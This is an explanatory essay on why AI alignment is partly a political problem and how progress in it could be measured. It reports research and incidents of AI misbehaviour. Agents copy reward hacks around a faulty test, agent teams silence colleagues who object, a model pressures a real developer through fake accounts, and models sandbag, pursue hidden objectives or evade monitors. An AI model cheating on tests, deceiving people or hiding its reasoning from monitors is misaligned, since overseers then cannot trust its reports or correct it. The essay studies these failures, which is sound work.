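| Anna | Both sides | Opinion | Decline |
| Ben | Opinion | Decline | Both sides |
| Carol | Decline | Both sides | Opinion |

Two of the three prefer presenting both sides to giving an opinion, two prefer giving an opinion to declining, and two prefer declining to presenting both sides. Whatever the company picks, a majority would prefer another option. If the company holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the answer.

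The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785. Not every disagreement follows it, but Großmann cites similar later results to argue that no single objective can meet every reasonable demand people make of an AI system.

Work that looks purely technical can involve such choices too. In 2016 researchers removed biased associations from a program's representation of English words. They had to judge which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning, and they broke the link between "receptionist" and women but kept the one between "queen" and women. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that values strongly influence experimental work on alignment and that researchers handle this badly. He wants them to state the values behind their choices and let people outside the field, including the public, examine those values.

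An AI system can also change the values that developers are trying to align it with. Suppose a company sells chatbots as companions to lonely people. After five years, many of its customers prefer the chatbot to their neighbours and say in a survey that they want chatbots to be more like friends. The company can truthfully report that its product matches its users' values, but the product helped to form those values. Großmann calls this performative target shift. It is a serious problem for defining alignment by what people approve of, because a system could meet the definition by changing what they approve of.

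### Agreeing on how to decide

People can agree on a procedure without agreeing on the answer. When two children share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece, even if both think they deserve more.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) make a similar proposal for AI, arguing that the right target for alignment is a set of principles produced by a fair process. They reject two more familiar targets, people's intentions and the formula that an AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, because both leave too much unspecified once a system works in many settings and for several parties. If a landlord's chatbot negotiates with a tenant, for example, what helps the landlord may hurt the tenant, and the formula doesn't specify whom the chatbot should help. They also think these targets are justified in the wrong way, because people who disagree about values are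 owed reasons they could accept for how a system treats them.

Großmann objects that this only moves the difficulty from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but people often find the second task easier. Voters who will never agree about abortion or taxes usually accept the result of an election. Still, the example of Anna, Ben and Carol shows how much depends on the details. A chatbot with users in most of the world's countries also has no electorate, and for now companies write the principles themselves.

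LaCroix objects that a fair process deals with only one of the three axes. Developers could take their principles from a fair assembly and still train the model on a score that doesn't capture them, or be unable to check what it had learned. GPT-4o supports this, since it flattered people even though OpenAI's written standard discouraged flattery. A more democratic process would very probably have led to the same rule and the same fault.

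### Ten loyal assistants

The argument's second step is that alignment would still fall short even if each system did exactly what its own principal wanted. The philosopher Steven Umbrello calls this claim the "insufficiency critique" in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment* (Umbrello, 2026). Großmann says that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group may not be aligned even if each of its members is.

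The overfished lake gives a clear example. Say that each of the ten boat owners now has an AI assistant that is perfectly loyal to him. An extra tonne of fish earns its owner £1,000 and destroys £2,000 worth of future catch, which the ten would have shared equally. By landing the extra tonne, an owner therefore gains

£1,000 − £200 = £800,

whatever the others do. A loyal assistant will advise him to land it. But if all ten owners take this advice, each of them ends up with

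£1,000 − 10 × £200 = −£1,000.

No assistant has disobeyed, lied or made a mistake. More obedient assistants wouldn't help, because the owners would still have no agreement with each other.

Someone who defines alignment by what is good for society would reply that these assistants were never aligned, because an aligned one would have warned its owner about the lake or refused to help. The problem then becomes choosing what to align assistants to. An owner is unlikely to buy an assistant that gives the other nine owners' interests the same weight as his own, unless he knows the others have all bought the same kind.

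Systems can also do harm by making something easier. Many public institutions depend on the effort required to use them. Suppose a town's planning office has three staff and receives 40 objections a month. Residents then start using AI to write their objections, and 4,000 arrive, all polite, accurate and sincere. Each system has helped its user exercise a legal right, but the office can no longer read them all. Großmann adds that a small gain in ability can matter a lot when it removes the last obstacle. A gang that has given up on hacking an unfamiliar kind of computer system might succeed once an AI explains how such systems work, even if each explanation would be acceptable by itself.

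### A team that does worse than its members

These examples rest on reasoning. Experiments in which agents work together have produced more mixed results than Großmann's conclusion suggests.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks both to a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent and to a team of agents running the same model. Ten tasks involved giving business advice in situations based on US regulators' cases against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued by discriminating between borrowers. The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles in the data tended to be false. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection,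 when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

On average, the teams were better than the single agent at reaching the business goal but worse on ethics. An AI judge scored the ethics of the business advice from 1 to 7 using Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. The single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher than the teams'. The single agent also refused more often, and refusals received perfect marks, but it was still 2.27 points ahead when Shen and colleagues counted only proposals that attempted the task. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also judged the teams' advice less ethical.

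Records of the work suggest two reasons. Manager agents split each job into pieces, and an agent asked only to search the web or project next year's revenue didn't consider how the whole plan would affect people. Some agents that saw more of the plan raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one attempt at the news task, an agent designed a method that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent, which had built a more balanced method itself, approved it without comment.

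The agent that projected revenue may have done nothing wrong, since it couldn't see who would suffer. This is some evidence that acceptable parts can add up to a bad whole. But the agents that cut off their objecting colleagues, or approved work without checking it, behaved badly themselves.

A better model, Claude Opus 4.5, also removed much of the difference. On an ethics scale from 0 to 1, the gap between a single agent and a team shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on business advice and from 0.15 to less than 0.01 on sepsis. On the news task the gap stayed at 0.14, although single agents and teams both improved by 0.21. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two OpenAI models. Better agents therefore made better teams in most of these tests, but developers couldn't have relied on that happening.

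### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study whether agents learn to cheat from each other. Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing a program that recognises the faulty test and prints the expected answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed that test, or stop and report the fault.

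The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Rejecting a cheat therefore gave only partial protection, probably because other agents could still learn from it how to pass the faulty test. Agents also treated acceptance as permission. When Vaid told agents working alone only that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents working in teams who saw an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

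Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Over the next four rounds the share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%. Every agent in these networks followed the rule on the next problem, but in another experiment, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

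These failures came from flaws in the individual agents. Every agent had a clear rule and a permitted way out, and an agent that respected the rule would not have broken it because a teammate had. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that better training can protect a team as well as an individual, though it doesn't mean the model is immune. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid's results show most clearly that developers can't rely on testing one agent at a time, since an auditor who watched GPT-5.6 Luna work alone would have reported 7% and missed the 94%.

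Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met, so the example of the ten loyal assistants supports his conclusion better than the experiments do. The experiments leave more work for engineers, but in the lake example the owners have to negotiate.

### A project with a finish line

The philosophers Friederich and Dung (2026) think the usual way of talking about alignment is itself a danger. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, they argue that it treats alignment like the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. That programme had one goal, it was a job for scientists and engineers, and everyone could tell in July 1945 that the bomb worked. Friederich and Dung identify five assumptions behind this way of talking about "solving alignment" and argue that each may be false. The table gives an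 independent reason to doubt each one.

| Assumption | What it means | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is binary | A system is either aligned or it isn't | GPT-4o flattered its users but still did most of what they asked |
| It is a natural kind | It is a single real category, as gold is, whatever people choose to call it | Grietzer counts six different problems that go by the name |
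| It is mainly technical and scientific | Researchers can solve it without settling whose aims count | The patrol program worked as designed and still treated the north of the town unfairly |
| It is realistically achievable | Enough effort will produce a solution | No general method can verify every system, and people's aims keep changing |
| It is clearly operationalizable | People can describe a test that would show whether they had succeeded | A model may behave well only because it recognises the test |

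Friederich and Dung argue that this framing may lead society to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. If people see alignment as a puzzle with a definite answer, a company that announces the answer appears to have earned the right to go ahead, and asking who will benefit seems like changing the subject. OpenAI's 2023 superalignment plan, with its four-year deadline, fits this framing well.

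But the same framing can also slow deployment. MIRI treats alignment as a problem that is either solved or unsolved, and wants AI development to stop until it is solved. The framing's overall effect on deployment depends on whether governments listen more to companies that promise a solution or to critics who point out that there isn't one yet.

*Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, criticises a focus on superintelligence that puts technical alignment ahead of democratic governance in budgets and attention. Its example is the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to alignment-focused safety research. That is a lot for a research field, but Anthropic's commitments for the coming year, mostly for computing, average more than that every two days. If governance lacks money, alignment research is hardly its main competitor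 for funding.

Others go further and argue that alignment is the wrong goal. Nuclear weapons reliably do what their owners want, but they still endanger people because of what those owners may want. An AI system that reliably follows instructions could help one biologist cure a disease and another design one. Better alignment also makes AI more useful, so companies can sell it sooner and to more people. On this view, powerful AI will eventually reach careless and malicious people whatever its first developers do, and safety is a permanent task for institutions, like keeping the peace.

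The nuclear comparison also supports technical work. Engineers take great care to ensure that a bomb won't explode when dropped, and if weapons did go off by accident, the world would be more dangerous however good its treaties were.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a more moderate position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They want a broad set of defences, including alignment, and call resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected. They expect AI to transform society, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but think these institutions need serious reform.

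If they are right about the pace, institutions will have some time to adapt. This is plausible for harms that arrive as people adopt AI, such as the flood of planning objections. It is less reassuring about the hacking incidents of 2026, because the companies that Claude models broke into hadn't adopted AI.

### Why someone still has to steer

Technical researchers can reply that they rarely claim their work would be enough. Soares, for example, wants the world to stop developing such systems. Carlsmith once pictured solving alignment as building systems that people would willingly give almost unlimited power, but he now thinks this is the wrong standard. His own definition doesn't rule out misuse. Researchers can specialize in one part of a problem without thinking it is the whole problem, although critics sometimes answer that what people work on reveals more than what they say. Großmann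 is right that alignment is insufficient, but few of the people he is arguing with deny it.

They can also reply that steering an AI is much the same problem whoever does it. A dictator, an elected parliament and a company would all object if their model faked the totals of ten invoices instead of fixing the program. The problem does vary somewhat, because one person's orders may be easier for a system to follow than principles that balance many people's claims. Still, most of the faults that developers found in 2025 and 2026, from blackmail to breaking into strangers' computers, were behaviours hardly anyone wanted.

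But the methods that train a model to refuse questions about nerve gas could also train it to refuse questions about a massacre that a government wants people to forget. If researchers make models easier to steer without changing who controls them, they help whoever already has control.

The strongest reply is that institutions can't make AI systems behave in ways that nobody knows how to produce. If a parliament requires chatbots never to deceive their users, but nobody knows how to train an honest model, officials can fine companies or ban chatbots, but they can't get honest ones. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses show how technical and political work depend on each other. Engineers must be able to build a sealed laboratory before a rule requiring researchers to use one can work, and the laboratory doesn't help if researchers work down the corridor because it is quicker.

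*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to a marriage, which people maintain but never solve. One reader replied that an automated system able to manage and negotiate well in general would surely count as a solution. It might, but people would first have to trust the system to negotiate for them, and they would still face the original problem of deciding whom it should favour.

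### Building institutions before the problem is solved

Someone who accepts the political argument would start working on institutions now. Großmann warns that waiting for an alignment solution that may never come could delay measures people already need.

LaCroix matches institutions to the three axes. Regulators, standards bodies and liability law can limit what developers aim for. Audits, incident reports and independent evaluators can spread information that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. Public consultation and representation can give affected people a say. In the town with the patrol program, a regulator could require a victim survey, an auditor could compare the patrols with the survey results, and people from the north could sit on the committee that decides whether the program continues. They would need votes, because a company or police force can consult people and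 then ignore them.

Developers would also have to test agents in the groups they will work in. Adding a reviewer isn't enough, since Shen and colleagues found that simple forms of review didn't close the gap between teams and single agents. The timing of a correction seems to matter more. In one of Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after an honest agent's warning if the cheat hadn't yet been marked as accepted, but 82% did if it had. Vaid therefore suggests accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before then. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance also reduced copying of a cheat, from 96% of agents to 68%.

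Resilience would take money and spare capacity. The planning office might need more staff, software that groups similar objections, and direct contact with the companies whose products are writing them. Großmann wants developers and affected institutions to respond to such problems together, and wants the people who deploy an agent to remain identifiable and accountable for what it does. These measures suit harm that builds up visibly. They would do much less against a failure that left nobody able to respond, so anyone who expects such a failure has good reason to fund steering first.

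## How progress would be measured

Funders of this work, whether it is on steering AI systems or on institutions, need a way to tell if it is succeeding. A scientist would ask how well researchers can predict a model's behaviour before they see it. An engineer would ask how often models misbehave. Someone who holds the political view would ask what companies have promised, whether they have kept their word, and who can check. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a company might halve its models' rate of misbehaviour without knowing why, and drop an important promise in the same month.

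### Predictions made in advance

Explaining a fault afterwards is weak evidence of understanding. OpenAI's staff worked out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins only after it had done so for months. A harder test is for researchers to write down what a training run will produce, carry it out, and compare the result with their prediction.

They also have to beat a guess that takes no understanding at all. Suppose two in ten training runs produce a model that flatters people. Somebody who knows only this can give every run a 20% chance. One common way to score such forecasts counts the outcome as 1 if the fault appears and 0 if it doesn't, squares the gap between forecast and outcome, and takes the average. Lower is better, and the constant guess of 20% scores

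0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16.

A theory that scores no better than 0.16 has added nothing. If the fault turned up in only one run in a hundred, the constant guess would score about 0.01, and researchers would need many runs to show that their theory did better. That many runs would be practical only with small models, so researchers would still have to argue that the result holds for large ones.

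The field is far from measuring progress this way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluator METR, calls the science of losing control of AI nascent, "to put it generously", and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

Agreement between independent groups is easier to get, but two groups can agree about what happened and disagree about why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise run by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's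 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had recognised that they were being tested. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect better behaviour in real use, and nobody could tell which is right by counting more runs of the same exercise.

### Audits with a planted fault

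Researchers can also plant a fault in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They wrote fictional documents about biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained a model on the documents and taught it to exploit some of the biases. The model then exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

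Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model. The three that could examine its weights and training data discovered its hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed to find it.

Three successes are encouraging, but the task was easier than a real audit. The teams knew that the model had a hidden aim, and the training data contained documents that pointed to it. An aim that developed by accident during reinforcement learning might leave no such evidence.

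A later exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), went worse. An AISI team and its partners studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. One group prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second group tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. A little extra training on one correct example of the task brought the sandbagging models back to full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

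Including honest models was a good idea, because an auditor who flags every model will find every planted fault. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 hide a fault, and a test catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the honest models. It will flag about 50 honest models and 9 faulty ones, so roughly five in six flags will be wrong. A fair score therefore needs both the share of faults found and the share of false alarms, measured over many models with different kinds of fault.

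### What a cheating rate means

Engineers have more numbers to work with. AISI, for example, measures how often models cheat in its hacking exercises. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut that a task's rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%.

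With that many runs, chance alone can easily move each figure by two or three percentage points, so the first three results are no evidence that OpenAI's models were getting better or worse. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to attribute to chance, though it could still depend on which exercises AISI chose.

An average rate can also hide where an agent cheats. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario out of 25, and never in the others, would have the same 4% rate as one that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. But the first agent might be safe for a firm whose work never resembles that one scenario.

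Like audit scores, misbehaviour rates from scenarios chosen to cause trouble don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic (2026), for example, says one set of simulations, covering models from six developers, shows what its researchers found when they looked for serious misbehaviour.

### Three thousand clean trials

Rates are least informative about the failures people fear most, since a grave failure may never occur in testing at all. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians commonly take as an upper limit the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

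(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, that supports only the claim that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. If people then used the model ten million times a day, that result would still be consistent with nearly 10,000 failures a day. Supporting a claim of less than one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

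Even that assumes the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers run each of 25 scenarios 120 times, they have 3,000 trials but only 25 situations. A model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again, so repeat runs add little information about untested situations. If each scenario counts as one trial, the limit is 3/25, or 12% of situations. The formula also can't cover failures that occur only under conditions testers never create, such as a model detecting that nobody can switch it off.

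Records of real use avoid some of these difficulties. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both deception and going beyond the task. But nobody knows how many uses those cases came from or how many others went unnoticed, so the list can't be used to calculate how often such incidents happen.

In March METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody then knew about Anthropic's January incident, which involved an early version of the same model. Anthropic came across the transcript while gathering material to share with METR, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*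 (2026). METR's statement about public use was still correct, but a few weeks without a known incident are reassuring only if someone would have noticed one.

### Promises, access and grades

If political progress is measured by the share of safety commitments that companies keep, companies can raise their scores by promising less. A company that keeps eight of its ten commitments scores 80%, while a rival that makes only two trivial ones can easily score 100%.

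Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of more capable models, has caused an argument of this sort. The third version dropped earlier commitments to slow or stop development unilaterally if the company couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Nathan Calvin, who works for an AI safety advocacy group, included this change in a list of reasons to doubt the company. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He also lists sacrifices Anthropic made for safety in the past year, including strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Readers can check most items on both lists, but they can't check how much weight each one deserves.

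Some commitments take effect only when a model crosses a threshold, so someone has to decide whether it has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by a security blogger, notes that the company's best tests of this ability had stopped being useful because the models did too well on them. Outsiders therefore needed a better measurement before they could tell whether Anthropic was honouring its policy.

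Access for outside evaluators has improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an assessment of the agents they use internally. In the autumn, Anthropic gave METR much wider access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but outsiders still had to rely on METR's account of much of the evidence, so a measure of access should record what the public can see as well as what evaluators can.

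The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tries to summarise all this in a single grade for each company. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff gathered evidence on eight companies from public documents and a questionnaire, then sorted it under 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. A panel of independent experts graded each company in each area. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, while Google DeepMind got a C and the other five were in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

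The index is useful for comparing companies, and a low ranking can embarrass a company. But the experts can grade only what they can see, so a company that writes good documents has an advantage over one that takes good precautions without publicizing them. Averaging the grades is a worse problem, because a company with an A in five areas and an F for preventing catastrophe would get a B+. The Institute also has a cause to promote, but it publishes the evidence behind the grades, so readers can reach their own conclusions.

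Laws and budgets need the same scrutiny. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year, mostly for computing, total about $70 billion, so the fine alone is unlikely to change its plans. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team shows why safety budgets should be measured by what the team receives rather than what the company announces.

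### One risk report, read three ways

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment to be low. The argument consists of eight claims. The one that supports most of the others is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning an ability to evade the company's tests and monitoring without leaving evidence.

A small calculation shows why so much depends on that claim. Suppose that before testing there is a one-in-ten chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims, and that a safe model always passes the tests. If a dangerous model would manage to pass only 5% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance that this one is dangerous to

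(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%.

If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model being tested is dangerous only to about 8%. The two cases have the same test result but differ in how good the model is at hiding.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

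If nobody can rule out bad aims, and monitoring might miss them, the best remaining reason for calm is that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. That was a fair reason in July 2026, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

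A scientist would rate the report poorly because its main claims use words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which make it hard to say what later event would prove them wrong. Cotra similarly finds the safety claims of AI companies in general too imprecise to confirm or refute.

An engineer would judge the report more favorably, because it contains much that a company could act on. Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months. It also admitted that, in one instance, agents worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, one of several errors Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Finding and publishing such mistakes is part of the repair loop. METR's doubts about the monitoring count heavily against this favorable judgment, because the loop can't fix faults that nobody sees.

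The episode is probably the best of the three on the political measure. Anthropic let outsiders read an internal document and then publish harsh criticism of it without redactions. But the reviewers worked only from the document and couldn't examine the systems it described. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, and nobody had the right to halt its models over the review's findings.

Anthropic and METR both called the risk "low", but recording only that word would leave out most of what METR said.

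### When a measure becomes a target

Every measure described so far can improve without any gain in safety, especially once people's budgets or reputations depend on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some reportedly kept them in ambulances outside so that the four hours wouldn't start.

Scientists whose funding depended on successful predictions could predict easy things, or publish only the predictions that came true. Registering every prediction publicly beforehand would prevent the selective reporting. Auditors could plant faults that their own tools are good at finding, so it would help to have a rival group plant the faults instead.

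For engineers, the danger is training models on the tests used to measure them. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether companies' good results on alignment benchmarks show anything more than that the models learned in training to game those benchmarks. The same thing can happen to monitoring. Mowshowitz points to Anthropic's admission that it had exposed its models' visible reasoning to grading during training. Staff read that reasoning to find out what a model is doing. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behavior, and monitors will raise fewer alarms.

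A safety score can rise even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues combined dozens of models' results on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and knowledge, into one capability score per model. They used the combination that best accounted for the differences between models, then compared this score with results on popular safety benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and for a benchmark of moral judgement. Differences in general capability therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of the differences in these safety scores. A company could advertise progress on safety when all it had done was build a bigger model.

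A benchmark of this kind may still measure something people want, since a model that knows more will repeat fewer myths. But a higher score is poor evidence that safety research achieved anything, and money spent on raising the score is largely wasted if it was going to rise anyway. Scores on other benchmarks, including some for bias, did not rise with capability in this way, so Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability.

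Evaluators have since moved towards measuring what models tend to do, as well as what they know. CyberScoop reports that AISI did the kind of check Ren and colleagues asked for and found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat. AISI's researchers attribute differences in cheating rates to how companies train their models, so a falling rate would be a sign that companies had worked on the problem. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, has urged evaluators to search their test transcripts for cheating and share what they find, because cheating can also make ordinary benchmark scores meaningless.

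Political measures of progress are perhaps the easiest to satisfy on paper. A company can publish a longer safety policy, hire a friendly evaluator, or count its ordinary security staff as safety researchers. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish the evidence behind their conclusions, so that scientists with no stake in the company can judge the evaluators as well as the models. Competitors could also copy whatever worked.

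If evaluators published everything, developers could train their models on the tests. When Cotra's team at METR investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not release its prompts. Publishing methods and results while withholding some test scenarios makes an evaluation slightly less open, but it lets evaluators reuse those scenarios on the next model.

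## How much work remains and who should do it

A funder who sees that alignment research is making progress still has to ask how much work remains. Hiring a thousand engineers would help if the rest is careful work of a familiar kind, but they might achieve very little if it requires a new idea.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

Hubinger borrows a five-point scale from his colleague Chris Olah to describe how hard alignment might be. It might be trivial, or about as hard as building the steam engine, which took generations of practical improvement. It might be as hard as the Apollo programme, which took a vast workforce and government funding. It might be as hard as solving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. For example, anyone can check a school timetable for clashes, but finding one without clashes may take far longer.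 Finally, alignment might be impossible.

Olah drew curves above the scale to show what different groups believe about how hard alignment is. According to *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026), an essay that tries to quantify the scale, Anthropic's curve peaks between the steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near impossible. Apollo cost about $200 billion in today's money, which governments or AI companies could afford if they knew that alignment was a similar job. If alignment is closer to impossible, the essay argues, the only rational course is to stop before anyone builds superintelligence.

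### Counting person-years

The essay measures each task in person-years, the work one person does in a year.

| Task | Estimated person-years | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | Safety work only, from about 1700 to 1900 |
| Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | All the rocketry that led to it, from 1903 |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | Work since 1971, with no solution |
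| Alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far | Safety and alignment work since 2001 |

AI models produced most of these figures. Claude estimated the work on steam, Apollo and P versus NP, and both Claude and ChatGPT estimated the work on alignment. After searching for further evidence, Claude put alignment at 5,300 to 8,700 person-years in one attempt, while ChatGPT put it at 12,000 to 26,000. The essay gives no clear reason for the difference and takes the lowest and highest figures from all the attempts.

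The parts of the Apollo and alignment estimates add up to their totals, but the steam estimate has a mistake. It includes 10,000 to 20,000 person-years for boiler inspectors, described as 500 to 1,500 people working for 45 years, which comes to 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. Perhaps there were far fewer inspectors in the early years, which would lower the figure. If the description is right, the total for steam-engine safety rises to between 27,500 and 77,500 person-years.

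The essay compares how far each field had got after 10,000 person-years of work. Steam safety reached that point in the 1880s, when it was close to finished. Rocketry reached it in about 1950, when engineers were still testing captured German missiles and a Moon landing looked generations away. The essay puts alignment at about 10% complete, or perhaps 20% leaving out routine work, and concludes that it is probably harder than steam safety but easier than Apollo.

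Both halves of that conclusion are uncertain. If 3,600 to 27,000 person-years is 10% of the job, a figure described in the essay as a gut feeling, the whole job will take 36,000 to 270,000, which overlaps the corrected figure for steam. The Apollo estimate covers building the rockets as well as making them safe. If a tenth of that effort went on safety, it would be about 350,000 person-years, not far above the top of the range for alignment.

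P versus NP shows that the scale measures more than effort. Mathematicians have spent far less time on it than engineers spent on Apollo, and the essay's guess is that a solution would take a total of 6,000 to 60,000 person-years. It ranks above Apollo because few people can work on it and a government couldn't speed it up much by hiring more. Anyone who ranks alignment with P versus NP has to believe that most present research won't apply to superintelligence, and that success depends on an abstract advance that hardly anyone is pursuing. AI systems that solve hard mathematical problems may make such advances less dependent on a few gifted people, but someone still has to know which advance to ask the systems for.

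The essay argues that alignment probably doesn't need one great discovery, because safety in most industries comes from adding precautions and fixing weak points. It also argues that people could motivate a superintelligence even if it fully understood how they were doing it. The writer knows that he loves his family because of hormones that evolved for that purpose, and he is happy to go along with it. But he never became a sperm donor, which would have spread his genes much further. Evolution produced a man who is loyal to his wife and child but largely indifferent to what evolution selected for. Soares fears that training will make AI similarly indifferent to what it was trained for, so the example supports his worry at least as well as it supports the essay's argument.

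### Why an easier problem could still end badly

Hubinger expects developers to succeed if alignment is no harder than the steam engine. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes this. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle after four years of work. It had no brakes, which steam pumps had never needed, and Cugnot is said to have crashed it into a wall. An engineer who survives a crash like that can quickly fix the mistake. If the equivalent mistake in a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to fix it, however easy the fix was.

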